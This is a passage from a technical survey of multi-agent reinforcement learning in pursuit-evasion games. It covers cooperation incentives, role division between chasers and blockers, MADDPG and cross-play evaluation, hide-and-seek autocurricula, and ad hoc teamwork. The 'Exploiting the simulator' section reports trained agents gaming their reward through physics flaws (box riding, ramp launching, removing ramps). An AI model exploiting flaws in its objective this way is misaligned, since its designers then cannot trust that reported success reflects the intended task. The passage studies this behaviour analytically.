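| Its partner cooperates and it does not | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither cooperates | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Motive for not cooperating | Fear | Greed | Both |

Wolfpack produced all three, depending on the bonus and the radius. Fear arises because a pursuer that goes looking for its partner gets nothing if the partner catches the evader somewhere else. Greed may arise when one pursuer waits beside the evader and the other makes the catch as soon as it arrives, receiving r_team without having to wait.

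The remedy depends on why the pursuers fail to cooperate. In a Stag Hunt, hunting together and hunting alone are both Nash equilibria, so a better learning method may be enough to get the team to hunt together. The game with a penalty for lone attempts also meets the conditions for a Stag Hunt, with waiting as the safe choice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a pursuer earns more by hunting alone whatever its partner does. A better learning method might then only make the pursuers hunt alone more reliably, and the designer would have to change the reward.

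### Chasers and blockers

*Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) compared pursuers that shared the reward for a catch with pursuers that did not. One, two or three pursuers chased an evader around a square arena for up to 30 seconds, and any of them could catch it by touching it. Every agent, including the evader, learned independently with its own network. The pursuer that made the catch received a reward of 1, and when the reward was shared, every other pursuer also received 1.

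Pursuers that could accelerate at least as hard as the evader caught it about 99% of the time even when alone, so partners had little to add. Pursuers with 80% of the evader's acceleration rarely succeeded alone, and each extra pursuer raised the capture rate. Tsutsui and colleagues compared these teams with a prediction for pursuers whose chances are independent of one another:

Hₙ = 1 − (1 − H₁)ⁿ

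Here H₁ is the success rate of a lone pursuer and Hₙ that of n pursuers. If a lone pursuer succeeded in 10% of hunts, for example, two would succeed in 19% and three in 27%. The teams improved much more than predicted, except for pairs with individual rewards.

With local rewards, both pursuers ran at the evader. With a shared reward, one chased it while the other took a different route and blocked its escape. Local rewards do harm here, as results from the Pursuit grid world suggested, because a pursuer gets no reward for blocking.

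To measure the roles, Tsutsui and colleagues mapped where each agent spent its time and correlated each pursuer's map with the evader's. The correlation is high for a chaser, which follows the evader, and low for a blocker.

| Team | Correlation with the evader's map, for each pursuer |
|---|---|
| One pursuer | 0.95 |
| Two, individual reward | 0.83, 0.78 |
| Two, shared reward | 0.65, 0.01 |
| Three, individual reward | 0.41, 0.56, 0.45 |
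| Three, shared reward | 0.17, 0.54, 0.03 |

An idle pursuer would also have a correlation near 0, but the high capture rate of the pairs with a shared reward makes that unlikely. Tsutsui and colleagues infer that the two pursuers sometimes swapped roles, because the distances they covered overlapped somewhat from hunt to hunt. In pairs, the chaser caught more evaders than the blocker, but in teams of three the blockers caught more.

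Teams of three did about equally well with either reward. Tsutsui and colleagues suggest that the small arena helped, because pursuers with individual rewards also used its edges and their partners' movements to cut off the evader. One of the journal's reviewers found it hard to call this cooperation when the pursuers did not share the reward. Tsutsui and colleagues accept that it is a more limited form of cooperation, and compare it to the way groupers and moray eels hunt together but do not share their catch.

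The reviewer's objection seems too strict. A pursuer rewarded only for its own catches may still learn to stand where its partner's chase will drive the evader. Although it acts for its own benefit, its choice depends on its partner, and the team catches more. However, the results for three pursuers do not establish that this happened often. The pursuers' maps all matched the evader's to a similar degree, so on average they did not divide the roles clearly.

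Tsutsui and colleagues also counted a hunt as a success if the evader left the arena, although the pursuers had received no reward for this during training. They reason that a trained evader usually leaves because the pursuers have pressured it.

The trained pursuers could also hunt evaders they had not trained against. Ten people each steered an evader with a joystick through 50 hunts per condition, and again the larger teams succeeded more often. The evaders steered by people were easier to catch than the trained ones. Lone pursuers sometimes behaved oddly, such as by stopping in a corner, but teams rarely did.

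### Hunting by distance

Tsutsui and colleagues then wrote simple rules by hand to see whether they would produce the same roles. The pursuer closer to the evader chases it. When the first pursuer is farther away, it chooses between a direct approach and a short cut, depending on whether its partner is within 0.4 (a fifth of the arena's width) of the evader. When the second pursuer is farther away, it goes to a point near the top or bottom of the arena and waits.

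This pair succeeded in 74.4% of its hunts, which took 12.9 seconds on average. The correlations with the evader's map were 0.60 for the first pursuer and 0.20 for the second, so the roles were similar to those of the trained pair with a shared reward, though less distinct. The evader in this test had learned to escape the trained pair. It had no experience of the hand-written rules, which may have made it easier to catch.

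The rules are evidence that pursuers can take coordinated roles without elaborate reasoning. The pursuers still have to coordinate, because each must check whether its partner is closer to the evader. Tsutsui and colleagues copied the waiting points from the trained pair and gave the two pursuers different rules from the start. The pursuers therefore skipped the hardest part, which is discovering that one should wait while the other chases.

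It is less certain what the trained networks compute. When Tsutsui and colleagues mapped the networks' internal activity, situations with similar distances between pursuers and evader lay close together if the pursuers shared the reward, but this is only a correlation. The reviewers also pointed out that a network could contain an implicit model of its partner even if nobody had built one in. In response, Tsutsui and colleagues narrowed their claim to say only that collaborative hunting can arise without an explicit mechanism for reasoning about another agent's mind.

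### One table for two pursuers

Another way to encourage teamwork is to let the team learn the value of joint moves. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, with two pursuers and two evaders on grids of 5×5 and 8×8 cells. A single pursuer can catch an evader by landing on its cell. A caught evader stays in play, and the game ends after two captures or 200 steps. The evaders learn too. Atif and colleagues varied both sides' speed and stamina to create six settings.

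The pursuers used tabular Q-learning. Independent pursuers each kept a table for their own five moves and learned from their own rewards. Central pursuers had one table for all 25 joint moves and learned from the team's summed reward. In the main version, each central pursuer chose its move by averaging the table over its partner's possible moves. This can lead to relative overgeneralisation, as in the hunting game with a penalty for lone attempts.

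To separate coordination from individual skill, Atif and colleagues replaced one or both trained pursuers with pursuers that moved at random. If C is the number of captures per step, the gain from hunting together is

C(A, B) − C(A, random) − C(random, B) + C(random, random)

Suppose A and B make 0.10 captures per step together, A makes 0.05 with a random partner, B makes 0.06 with a random partner, and two random pursuers make 0.02. Compared with the random pair, A adds 0.03, B adds 0.04, and the two together add 0.08, so the gain is 0.01. If A and B hunted independently, their contributions would add up and the gain would be 0. Atif and colleagues counted a pair as coordinated only if it had a positive gain and either flanked evaders or gathered around them for a capture more often than random pursuers did.

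By this standard, the pursuers hardly coordinated. On the small grid, in 20 of 24 combinations of setting and learning method, both trained pursuers were near the evader at a capture more often than random pursuers were. But in 21 of the 24, they flanked the evader less often than random pursuers did, mostly because both came from the same side. Independent pursuers narrowly met the full standard in two combinations, but met it in neither once they stopped making the occasional random moves they had made in training. On the larger grid, no combination met the standard.

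With central learning, the pursuers coordinated no more than the independent ones and took up to 18 steps longer to make two captures. The exception was a version in which both pursuers took the best joint move instead of averaging. On the small grid, with faster evaders and unlimited stamina, it cut the time from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On the larger grid, it was 6 to 15% slower than averaging in every setting, probably because the team lacked experience. In at least 80% of cases, the team had never tried the joint move with the highest value.

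Atif and colleagues expected slower pursuers to coordinate more, because of the results of Tsutsui and colleagues' hunts. Instead, the pursuers gathered around a captured evader least often when the evaders were faster. The two studies may conflict less than this suggests, because the independent pursuers in the grid world received individual rewards, and two pursuers with individual rewards did not divide the roles in Tsutsui and colleagues' hunts either. The closest match to the pair that did divide the roles would be pursuers that learn separately but receive a team reward. Atif and colleagues trained such pursuers but did not measure their coordination.

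The study therefore gives little evidence about games that require teamwork. Atif and colleagues wrote a version of their game in which a capture takes two pursuers, but did not run it. Their results also may not apply to pursuers that use neural networks.

### Telling teamwork from coincidence

Each of these studies included some tests that could distinguish a coordinated team from several pursuers chasing the same target, but they left out some of the most direct ones.

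| Test | Leibo and colleagues | Tsutsui and colleagues | Atif and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the team with a prediction for independent hunters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measure where the pursuers are | Only whether in range | Yes | Yes |
| Swap in a random partner | No | No | Yes |
| Swap in a partner with different training | Yes, to estimate payoffs | No | Yes |
| Swap in a simple chaser | No | No | No |
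| Compare with a team of simple chasers | No | No | No |
| Hide the partner from view | No | No | No |

Pursuers can beat the formula for independent hunters without cooperating, because an evader that flees from one may run into another even if the two ignore each other. A fairer comparison would be a team of pursuers that had each trained alone, or that always headed straight for the evader. Tsutsui and colleagues came close to this by comparing each pursuer's moves with those a lone hunter would have made in the same situation. The chasers' moves matched the lone hunter's more closely than the blockers' did. Atif and colleagues think two pursuers that each chased the nearest evader would produce the pattern they saw, but they did not test such a pair.

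Partner swaps are most informative when the substitute is competent. A random partner is a poor hunter, so a team will usually do worse with one whether or not it had been coordinating, and Atif and colleagues had to subtract that loss. A simple chaser hunts well but pays no attention to its partner. If a trained pursuer catches as many evaders beside a chaser as beside its usual partner, the usual partner's training probably did not include much teamwork. (Researchers also swap partners to find out whether a team can cope with strangers, which is a separate question.)

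Checking whether the pursuers' moves are related can also be misleading. On the 8×8 grid, many moves had equal values because the pursuers had never tried them. Some versions of the program broke these ties by taking the first move on the list, which was a step to the right. Pursuers that followed this rule often moved the same way at the same time, and their moves were more closely related than those of pursuers that broke ties at random. They still did not coordinate by the stricter standard. The tie-breaking rule also changed which learning method was faster. Independent learners were faster in five of the six settings when they took the first move on the list, and central learners were faster in five when both methods broke ties at random.

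The most direct way to test whether a pursuer responds to its partner would be to hide the partner. Tan's 1993 experiments came close, since pursuers that could perceive their partner ended up making joint captures in fewer steps than pursuers that could not. With a trained network, blanking out the partner's position creates an input unlike any in its training, and the pursuer may hunt badly for that reason alone. A designer could instead train a second team that never sees its partners, or show each pursuer its partner's position from a different game, which would look normal but contain no information about what the partner was doing in the current one.

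## Tag and hide-and-seek: evaders that also learn

An evader that moves at random stays equally easy to catch throughout training, but one that learns gets harder to catch as it improves, so the capture rate depends on how well both sides learn. If a team catches its evader in 90% of games, the pursuers may be good, or the evader may have learned badly. If the rate stays at 50% throughout training, both sides may be improving at the same pace, or neither may be learning.

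### The tag game

Researchers often study learning evaders in a game of tag with continuous movement on an open plane. By default, PettingZoo's *Simple Tag* has three pursuers chase one faster evader around two round obstacles for 25 steps. Each collision gives the pursuers a reward of 10 and the evader a penalty of 10. The evader stays in play after a collision, so the pursuers gain more by trapping it, as pursuers did in MAgent, than by touching it once.

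The arena has no walls. Instead, the evader pays a penalty on every step that it spends near or beyond the edge. If x is its distance from the centre along one axis, the penalty is

0, if x is below 0.9

10 × (x − 0.9), if x is between 0.9 and 1

e to the power (2x − 2), up to a maximum of 10, if x is 1 or more

Three steps at a distance of 1.5 give the evader a total penalty of about 8.2, which is less than the penalty for one collision. An evader with pursuers close behind may therefore do better to leave the arena briefly than to turn back, so this edge confines it less than a wall would.

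### A critic for every player

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, trained both sides of this game using multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG). They wanted to solve the problems of non-stationarity, which is worse when an opponent is also learning, and of judging an agent's own action from a reward that depends on what everyone else does.

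They illustrate the second problem with N agents that each pick one of two actions at random and earn a reward of 1 only if all pick the first. The probability that a single try points a policy-gradient method in the right direction is 0.5ᴺ, which is 12.5% for three agents and 0.4% for eight. On every other try, the reward is 0 and the agents learn nothing.

In MADDPG, each agent has its own actor and its own critic. Training repeats four steps:

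1. Every agent acts on its own observation, with some random noise added so that it explores.
2. The algorithm stores what all the agents observed, did and received in a replay buffer.
3. It draws a batch of past steps from the buffer and corrects each critic. The critic's input includes the observations and actions of all the agents, opponents included.
4. It changes each actor's weights so that the actor chooses actions its critic rates more highly.

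In the third step, the algorithm moves agent i's critic towards the target

y = rᵢ + γQᵢ(x′, a′₁, a′₂, …, a′ₙ)

Here rᵢ is the agent's reward, x′ is everyone's next observation, and each a′ is the action that an agent's current policy would choose there. (To keep the target steady, the algorithm calculates it with copies of the networks that change slowly.) In the fourth step, it changes the actor's weights in the direction

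∇μᵢ(oᵢ) × ∇Qᵢ(x, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

The first factor measures how the agent's action μᵢ(oᵢ) changes with its weights, and the second measures how the critic's estimate changes with that action. For example, if the critic gives a higher value to a push slightly further north, the actor learns to push further north in similar situations. After training, the agents no longer need the critics.

The critic needs all four players' actions because, once those are given, changes in the players' policies no longer affect the next positions. But the value of a position still depends on how everyone will play afterwards, so the critic has to keep adjusting while the other agents learn.

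In tag, every agent can already see where the others are, so the critic's main extra inputs are the other players' actions and some of their velocities.

Separate critics also let MADDPG train opponents together, because a pursuer's critic can learn from the +10 reward for a collision while the evader's learns from the −10. VDN and QMIX cannot do this for two sides with opposite interests, because they split a single team value among the agents. MADDPG still fails at some coordination problems, such as the hunting game with a penalty for lone attempts.

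### Telling a good pursuer from a bad evader

Lowe and colleagues compared MADDPG with DDPG, a similar method in which each critic receives only its own agent's observation and action. They trained pursuers and evaders with each method, then paired every team of pursuers with every evader, a procedure called cross-play. The table gives the average number of touches per game.

| Evader's speed | Pursuers trained with | Touches of MADDPG's evader | Touches of DDPG's evader |
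|---|---|---|---|
| 30% faster than the pursuers | MADDPG | 11.0 | 16.1 |
| 30% faster than the pursuers | DDPG | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| Twice as fast as the pursuers | MADDPG | 0.202 | 0.405 |
| Twice as fast as the pursuers | DDPG | 0.298 | 0.321 |

MADDPG's pursuers touched DDPG's evader 71% more often than DDPG's pursuers did, but they touched MADDPG's evader only 7% more often. Lowe and colleagues base their conclusion that MADDPG's pursuers were far more successful on a comparison that changes both the pursuers and the evader: MADDPG's pursuers touched DDPG's evader 16.1 times, while DDPG's pursuers touched MADDPG's evader 10.3 times.

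When the evader was twice as fast, MADDPG's pursuers did better than DDPG's against DDPG's evader but worse against MADDPG's. Averaged over both evaders, the two teams made 0.30 and 0.31 touches. MADDPG's evader did better than DDPG's against both teams, with an average of 0.25 touches compared with 0.36. The central critic therefore seems to have helped the evader in the faster game, but not the pursuers. Each figure comes from only three training runs, so more runs could change these rankings.

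Testing each team only against an evader trained with the same method would have missed this. In the faster game, those tests gave 0.202 touches for MADDPG and 0.321 for DDPG, which could easily be misread as showing that MADDPG trains worse pursuers.

Lowe and colleagues also tried to stop agents from relying on the habits of one opponent. They gave each side several policies, called an ensemble, and picked one at random for each game. In a version of tag with four pursuers, each side had two policies. (Their tables call the evader the "adversary", whereas PettingZoo uses that word for the pursuers.)

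| Average collisions per game | Pursuers with one policy | Pursuers with two policies |
|---|---|---|
| Evader with one policy | 0.201 | 0.211 |
| Evader with two policies | 0.125 | 0.170 |

The pursuers and the evader each did better with two policies than with one, whether the opponent had one or two. The evader gained more. A second policy reduced its collisions by 38% against pursuers with one policy and by 19% against pursuers with two. An ensemble takes a lot of computation to train, because every policy needs its own games.

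### Training in circles

Opponents that both learn can also cycle through the same strategies without either improving. Suppose an evader can escape through a north gap or a south gap, and a pursuer can guard only one. If the pursuer guards the north gap, the evader learns to go south. The pursuer then learns to guard the south gap, and the evader switches back to the north. The capture rate is 100% just after the pursuer has adapted and 0% just after the evader has, so the final rate depends mostly on when training stops.

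Either side can guarantee itself a 50% chance of winning by choosing a gap at random, and neither can guarantee more. A pursuer that always guards the north gap may have a better record than one that chooses at random, because it caught its last opponent every time. But an evader that knew how both pursuers play would escape the one at the north gap in every game, and the random one in only half.

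Lowe and colleagues saw rewards oscillate in another of their games, where two agents had to pass a message that a third could not read. They attribute this to the agents continually adapting to each other.

A direct way to expose this kind of weakness is to freeze the pursuers and train a new evader against them from scratch. Because the pursuers no longer change, the evader has an ordinary single-agent learning problem. If the capture rate drops from 95% to 30%, the pursuers had learned to beat the evader they trained with, not evaders in general. Freezing the evader and training new pursuers tests the evader in the same way.

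Together, the two tests show how much room for improvement remains. Suppose the best possible new evader reduces the frozen pursuers' capture rate to 40%, and the best possible new pursuers catch the frozen evader 45% of the time. The frozen pursuers then guarantee a 40% capture rate, and no pursuers can guarantee more than 45%, so the frozen ones are within 5 points of the best possible guarantee.

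The new opponents may learn badly too. A poor new evader makes the frozen pursuers look stronger than they are, and poor new pursuers do the same for the frozen evader. Both errors make the gap look smaller than it is. Researchers can reduce the problem by training several new opponents and reporting the result against the one that performs best.

Cross-play takes less computation because it reuses existing opponents, but it can miss a weakness that none of them exploits. In the study by Tsutsui and colleagues, for example, the people who controlled evaders were easier to catch than the trained evader, so they did not fully test the pursuers.

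### One evader against five teams

In *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition* (2022), Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues used MADDPG to train three pursuers and a slightly advantaged evader in an arena without obstacles. They then kept the evader's policy fixed and replaced the pursuers with ones that followed simple rules. A "chaser" heads for the evader's current position at full speed, while an "interceptor" heads for the nearest point where it would meet the evader if the evader kept its speed and direction.

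| Pursuers | Collisions in 1,000 games |
|---|---|
| Three chasers | 144 |
| Two chasers, one interceptor | 907 |
| One chaser, two interceptors | 1,109 |
| Three interceptors | 1,377 |
| The original trained pursuers | 99,700 |

Each game lasted 1,000 steps, so the trained pursuers touched the evader about once every 10 steps, while the interceptors did so about once every 726.

The rules did badly partly because neither kind of pursuer takes its teammates into account. Chasers that all aim at the same faster evader tend to bunch up behind it. Interceptors head for where the evader would be if it ran straight, but this one ran in circles.

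The large gap does not prove that the trained pursuers were good in general, because they had learned alongside this evader for 100,000 games and may have specialised in its habits. To find out, Sharma and colleagues would have had to test them against other evaders. The collision count may also overstate the number of separate catches, because pursuers that pin an evader down can collide with it many times.

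Sharma and colleagues drew heatmaps of the evader's positions. Against the rule-following pursuers, it ran in tight circles with an average radius between 0.50 and 0.55, in an arena that extends from −1 to 1 in each direction. Against the trained pursuers, the average radius was between 0.75 and 0.85, and its path was much less regular. The trained pursuers probably kept driving it towards the edge.

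Sharma and colleagues interpret the tight circles as evidence that the evader's policy contains effective strategies that never appeared in games against the trained pursuers. This is possible, but a single habit, such as always turning away from the nearest pursuer, could produce both patterns, because the evader's path would change with the pursuers' movements. The training games also lasted only 25 steps, so the evader had no experience of most of each test game. All the results come from one trained evader, and the researchers say they need more data to confirm them.

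The evader's path revealed which team was chasing it. Sharma and colleagues divided the arena into a 5×5 grid, measured how long the evader spent in each cell, and gave the 25 numbers to several standard classifiers. These identified the team of pursuers in 96 to 99% of games. Random guessing among the five teams would have been right 20% of the time.

### What 999 captures establish

In *Emergent behaviors in multiagent pursuit evasion games* (Xu and Dang, 2025), two pursuers chased a learning evader on a walled grid. After training, the pursuers succeeded in 99.9% of 1,000 randomised trials, one of the highest success rates reported against an evader that learns.

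If 999 of 1,000 trials succeeded, the true success rate under the same conditions is very likely above 99.4%, so luck is not a serious concern. But more trials of the same kind would not show whether the pursuers could catch a different evader. If the trials varied the starting positions but kept the same trained evader, an evader that had failed to learn would produce the same figure as excellent pursuit.

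The game itself may also favour the pursuers. In the version mathematicians study on graphs, two pursuers can always catch the evader on a walled square grid if the two sides take turns, move at equal speed and see everything, and a pursuer only has to land on the evader's cell. Perfect play would then produce a success rate near 100%, and even the best evader could only delay capture. In such a game, the number of steps to capture and a comparison with two simple chasers would both be better measures of skill than the success rate.

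Xu and Dang describe how the pursuers hunted by defining six basic actions: flank, engage, ambush, drive, chase and intercept. Two pursuers can combine these in 21 ways, six where both take the same action and 15 where they take different ones.

They then sorted the paths of pursuers and evaders with K-means clustering. This method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each path to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its paths, and repeats until little changes. They found four cooperative strategies:

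- serpentine corner encirclement
- stepwise corner approach
- same-side edge confinement
- pincer flank attack

Three of the four seem, from their names, to depend on a corner or an edge, so these pursuers may do much worse without walls. Wu and colleagues had the same concern about earlier pursuers.

K-means divides any set of paths into the requested number of groups, even if no natural groups exist, and people must then interpret and name the groups. Xu and Dang also describe "lazy pursuit", in which one pursuer makes little effort while complementing the other's actions. This could be efficient teamwork, like the blocker that waits while its partner chases, or the pursuer may have learned to let its partner do the work. Removing the lazy pursuer and measuring how far the capture rate falls would help distinguish the two.

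### Hide-and-seek

A simple reward can lead to varied behaviour when both sides learn. Li (2023) describes a simulation in which pursuers earned 1 for a catch and the caught evader lost 1. The evaders learned to flock and swirl together, and the pursuers learned to disperse them.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, added objects that both sides can use. In their game of hide-and-seek, one to three hiders (the evaders) face one to three seekers (the pursuers) in a simulated space with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

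Seekers only have to see the hiders, not touch them. On each step, every hider receives 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. The seekers cannot move for the first 96 of the 240 steps, and neither team receives this reward during that time. Agents receive no direct reward for using boxes or ramps. An agent that strays too far from the play area receives −10.

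| Stage | New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | – |
| 2 | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it in place | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelter | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
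| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | Later |

Each new strategy gave the other team a harder problem to solve, and Baker and colleagues call the resulting series of problems an autocurriculum. Unlike the pursuer and evader that keep switching between two gaps, these teams added new skills at each stage.

In a test of training speed, the standard setup needed 132.3 million games to reach the fourth stage, which took 34 hours at more than 1,000 games per second. Runs with the two smallest batch sizes never reached that stage.

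All the agents shared one policy. Separate policies also reached all six stages but needed more games, much as in the Pursuit grid world. The central critic mattered more, since agents whose critics had no information about hidden objects and players never got past the third stage with the same amount of computation. This is stronger evidence than the tag results that central information helps, perhaps because agents in hide-and-seek see much less.

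Baker and colleagues take the hiders' defence against box riding as evidence of division of labour. During the preparation phase, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. These figures alone don't establish coordination, because extra hiders would lock more boxes even if each one went to the nearest. The recordings are better evidence. In a simpler version of the game, they show one hider dragging a box out of a corner and passing it to its partner, which had been fetching the ramp.

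Reward was a poor measure of progress. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to stop box riding, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues point out that a rating system such as Elo, used in chess, measures more reliably whether agents beat their earlier versions. It does not show whether they have learned something new or improved at something they could already do. Ratings also do not show cycles, because three strategies that each beat one of the others and lose to the third would all get the same rating.

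The researchers also tested the agents on five separate tasks, such as remembering where they started or building a shelter. Agents trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than two comparison groups on three tasks, but not on the other two. They learned shelter building a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. Their skill was apparently closely tied to hide-and-seek.

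### Exploiting the simulator

Riding a box works because of a flaw in the simulated world. Agents move by applying a force to themselves, which they can do even when they are not touching the ground. A seeker that stands on a box and holds on to it can therefore move the box along with itself. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last and, according to Quanta Magazine, did not anticipate box riding.

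The agents found other flaws as well. Packt Hub lists several that the researchers described:

- Hiders removed the ramps from the play area by abusing the way the simulator handles contact between objects.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at just the right angle and launched themselves into the air.
- Without a penalty for leaving the play area, some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

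All of these count as specification gaming, but they need different fixes. Hiders that run away forever stay out of sight but are no longer playing, so the reward was incomplete, and a penalty for leaving corrects it. Seekers that ride a box to the shelter do find the hiders, which is what they are rewarded for, so a designer would have to change the physics to stop them.

The last two of the six stages are box riding and the defence against it, so a simulator without the flaw might have produced only four. Baker and colleagues hoped that this kind of competition could lead to ever more complex behaviour, but they acknowledge that this environment probably has no further stages.

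A strategy can surprise the designers without exploiting any flaw. In another version of the game, two seekers collected food and three hiders had to protect it. The hiders learned to surround the seekers during the preparation phase, while the seekers were motionless. Two hiders pushed them into a corner, and the third then fetched a box to shut them in. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Learning to trap the seekers took about 70 billion steps of experience, and half as many when the researchers removed a penalty that kept the hiders away from the walls.

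### Preparing for other opponents and other maps

Baker and colleagues also used hide-and-seek to test how much variety agents need in training. They changed the number of players, boxes and walls from game to game, then removed this variation step by step.

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Random | Random | 6 |
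| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | None | 2 |

With random walls, even a single hider and seeker went through all six stages. Without walls, the smaller teams got through only two stages, and some hiders ran away carrying a box as a shield. The walls may have mattered because they made shelters easier to build, because their layout varied, or both, and these tests do not separate the two explanations.

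The agents also coped with somewhat larger games than they had trained on. When Baker and colleagues raised the number of hiders from three to as many as six, or the number of ramps from two to four, the hiders' reward fell only gradually.

Real pursuers may have to adapt during the chase. *Safe Cooperative Decision-Making for Multi-UAV Pursuit–Evasion Games via Opponent Intent Inference* describes a line of research that combines planning with learned policies so that they can. The pursuers maintain their capture performance in familiar environments and update their policy in unfamiliar ones as they gather information.

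The opponent is harder to prepare for than the map because it may choose its strategy to exploit the team. One approach is to train against many opponents and learn to recognise which one is present. In *TransAM*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) trained an evader this way in a version of tag. At the start of each game, their program randomly picked a team of three pursuers from a fixed pool, some trained and others following simple rules. The evader was not given the team's identity.

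The evader's network processed the evader's own recent observations, actions and rewards. During training, the network had to reconstruct what the pursuers had seen and done, which made it extract information about their policy. After training, the evader needed only its own experience. Wallace and colleagues report higher returns than with other methods across the games they tested, some of them cooperative.

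Sharma and colleagues' classifiers could identify a pursuing team from the evader's path alone, which suggests why this can work. But the classifiers had 1,000 steps of data, while an evader in a standard game of tag has 25 and may be caught before it recognises its pursuers.

The same approach could help pursuers, but its value depends on the pool of opponents. Wallace and colleagues trained their evader to maximise its average return over all the teams. An evader that always escaped nine of ten teams and never the tenth would have a high average return, but an opponent that could choose its strategy would always play like the tenth team.

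## Trained teams with unfamiliar, faulty or hostile members

Researchers usually train and test pursuers with the same partners, but a team in use may change. A pursuer may have to work with partners from another laboratory, the team may gain or lose members, a member may break down, or someone may try to make the team fail. These changes call for different responses. A pursuer should rely on a competent stranger but not on a hostile one, and it may be unable to tell them apart at the start of a hunt.

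### A newcomer among strangers

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent works with partners it never trained with. Barrett, Stone and Kraus (2011) ran the first experiments on it in *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain*. Their board wraps around, so it always takes four pursuers to surround the evader, which moves at random. The pursuers see the whole board but cannot send messages. A newcomer replaced one member of a four-pursuer team, and the measure was the average number of steps to capture over 1,000 hunts.

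The partners followed fixed programs. A "greedy" pursuer heads for the nearest free cell beside the evader. A "teammate-aware" pursuer works out which member should take which side, and may give up its own place to a partner that is farther away. Two other types choose some of their moves at random. Students wrote the remaining partners for a class assignment. Barrett and colleagues used the 12 of 41 student programs that could capture the evader within 15 steps on average on a 5×5 board.

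The newcomer chose its moves by planning rather than with a trained network. Before each move, it simulated many continuations of the hunt, using a model of how its partners behave, and picked the move that worked out best. For comparison, the newcomer also hunted using a copy of its partners' program.

| Partners | Board | What the newcomer knew | Steps when copying | Steps when planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
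| Greedy | 5×5 | Their program | 7.74 | 5.50 |
| Teammate-aware | 5×5 | Their program | 7.41 | 5.92 |
| Greedy with random moves | 20×20 | Their program | 78.48 | 24.00 |
| Aiming at random cells around the evader | 20×20 | That they were one of the four types | 173.46 | 27.83 |
| Any mix of the four types | 20×20 | The four types | 96.32 (copying a random type) | 20.19 |
| Student teams | 20×20 | The four types, all of them wrong | 37.83 | 26.47 |

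Planning with the right model of one's partners beat copying them every time, but this comparison overstates the value of understanding them. A pursuer that looks ahead hunts better than one that follows a simple rule. A cleaner test keeps the planner and changes only its model of its partners. With teammate-aware partners on the 5×5 board, the planner needed 5.92 steps with the right model and 9.97 when it modelled them as greedy. The planner with the wrong model did worse than a newcomer that copied its partners without planning.

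Two pursuit strategies that each work well can also perform badly when mixed. Teams of four greedy pursuers averaged 7.74 steps and teams of four teammate-aware pursuers averaged 7.41, but teams with one greedy and three teammate-aware pursuers averaged 13.75. The teammate-aware pursuers probably left a particular side of the prey for the greedy one, which went to whichever side was nearest.

### Working out who the partners are

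When the newcomer did not know its partners' type, it started with equal probabilities and updated them after every move with Bayes' rule:

P(type | moves) = P(moves | type) × P(type) / P(moves)

In one position that Barrett and colleagues describe, a greedy partner with random moves takes a particular step with probability 0.119, and a partner that aims at random cells takes it with probability 0.388. If only these two types were possible and equally likely, seeing that step would raise the probability of the second type to 0.388 / (0.388 + 0.119), or 77%. Seeing it again in the same position would raise it to 91%. Identification was therefore cheap. On the 20×20 board, not knowing the type cost the newcomer at most about three steps. (Barrett and colleagues give both 24.39 and 26.14 steps for a newcomer that knew it.)

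None of the newcomer's models matched the student teams. On the 5×5 board, hunts averaged 10.26 steps when the newcomer used only its four models, barely better than the 10.40 with the student's own fourth pursuer. When the newcomer also learned a model of its partners during the hunt, the average fell to 7.98. This is surprising, because the learned model had only about 27 examples by the end of a hunt and predicted the partners' last moves correctly just 26% of the time, compared with 20% for picking one of the five moves at random. Barrett and colleagues think the learned model helped mainly by freeing the newcomer from jams, where it kept expecting a partner to move out of the way.

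These newcomers knew the rules of the game, saw the whole board and joined reasonably competent partners, advantages that a trained pursuer often lacks. A longer follow-up, *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2016), tested newcomers with more than 40 unknown teams in pursuit. Its algorithm, PLASTIC, reuses what a newcomer learned from earlier partners, and it adapted quickly to the new ones. PLASTIC assumes that new partners resemble old ones to some degree, although the researchers did nothing to ensure this. They also point out that the task gets harder when partners react to the newcomer, which must then predict how its own moves will change theirs.

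### Conventions that only one team knows

A trained network has learned habits, many of them arbitrary, that worked with its training partners. It usually has no explicit model of its partners to update. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in a task similar to the last moves of a surround. Four agents start on the centre cell of a 5×5 grid and have to reach four different goals.

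Agents that each learned with PPO scored 990 with copies of themselves but 77 with partners from another run of the same training program. Separate runs settle on different ways of assigning agents to goals. If pursuers fixed their sides in the same way, a newcomer would fill the side its three partners had left open only one time in four, and four pursuers from four different runs would do no better than if they chose sides at random.

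Agent indication may worsen this problem because it lets a team settle on an assignment that depends only on the labels. A rule such as "take the free side nearest to you" needs no private agreement and should transfer more easily to new partners.

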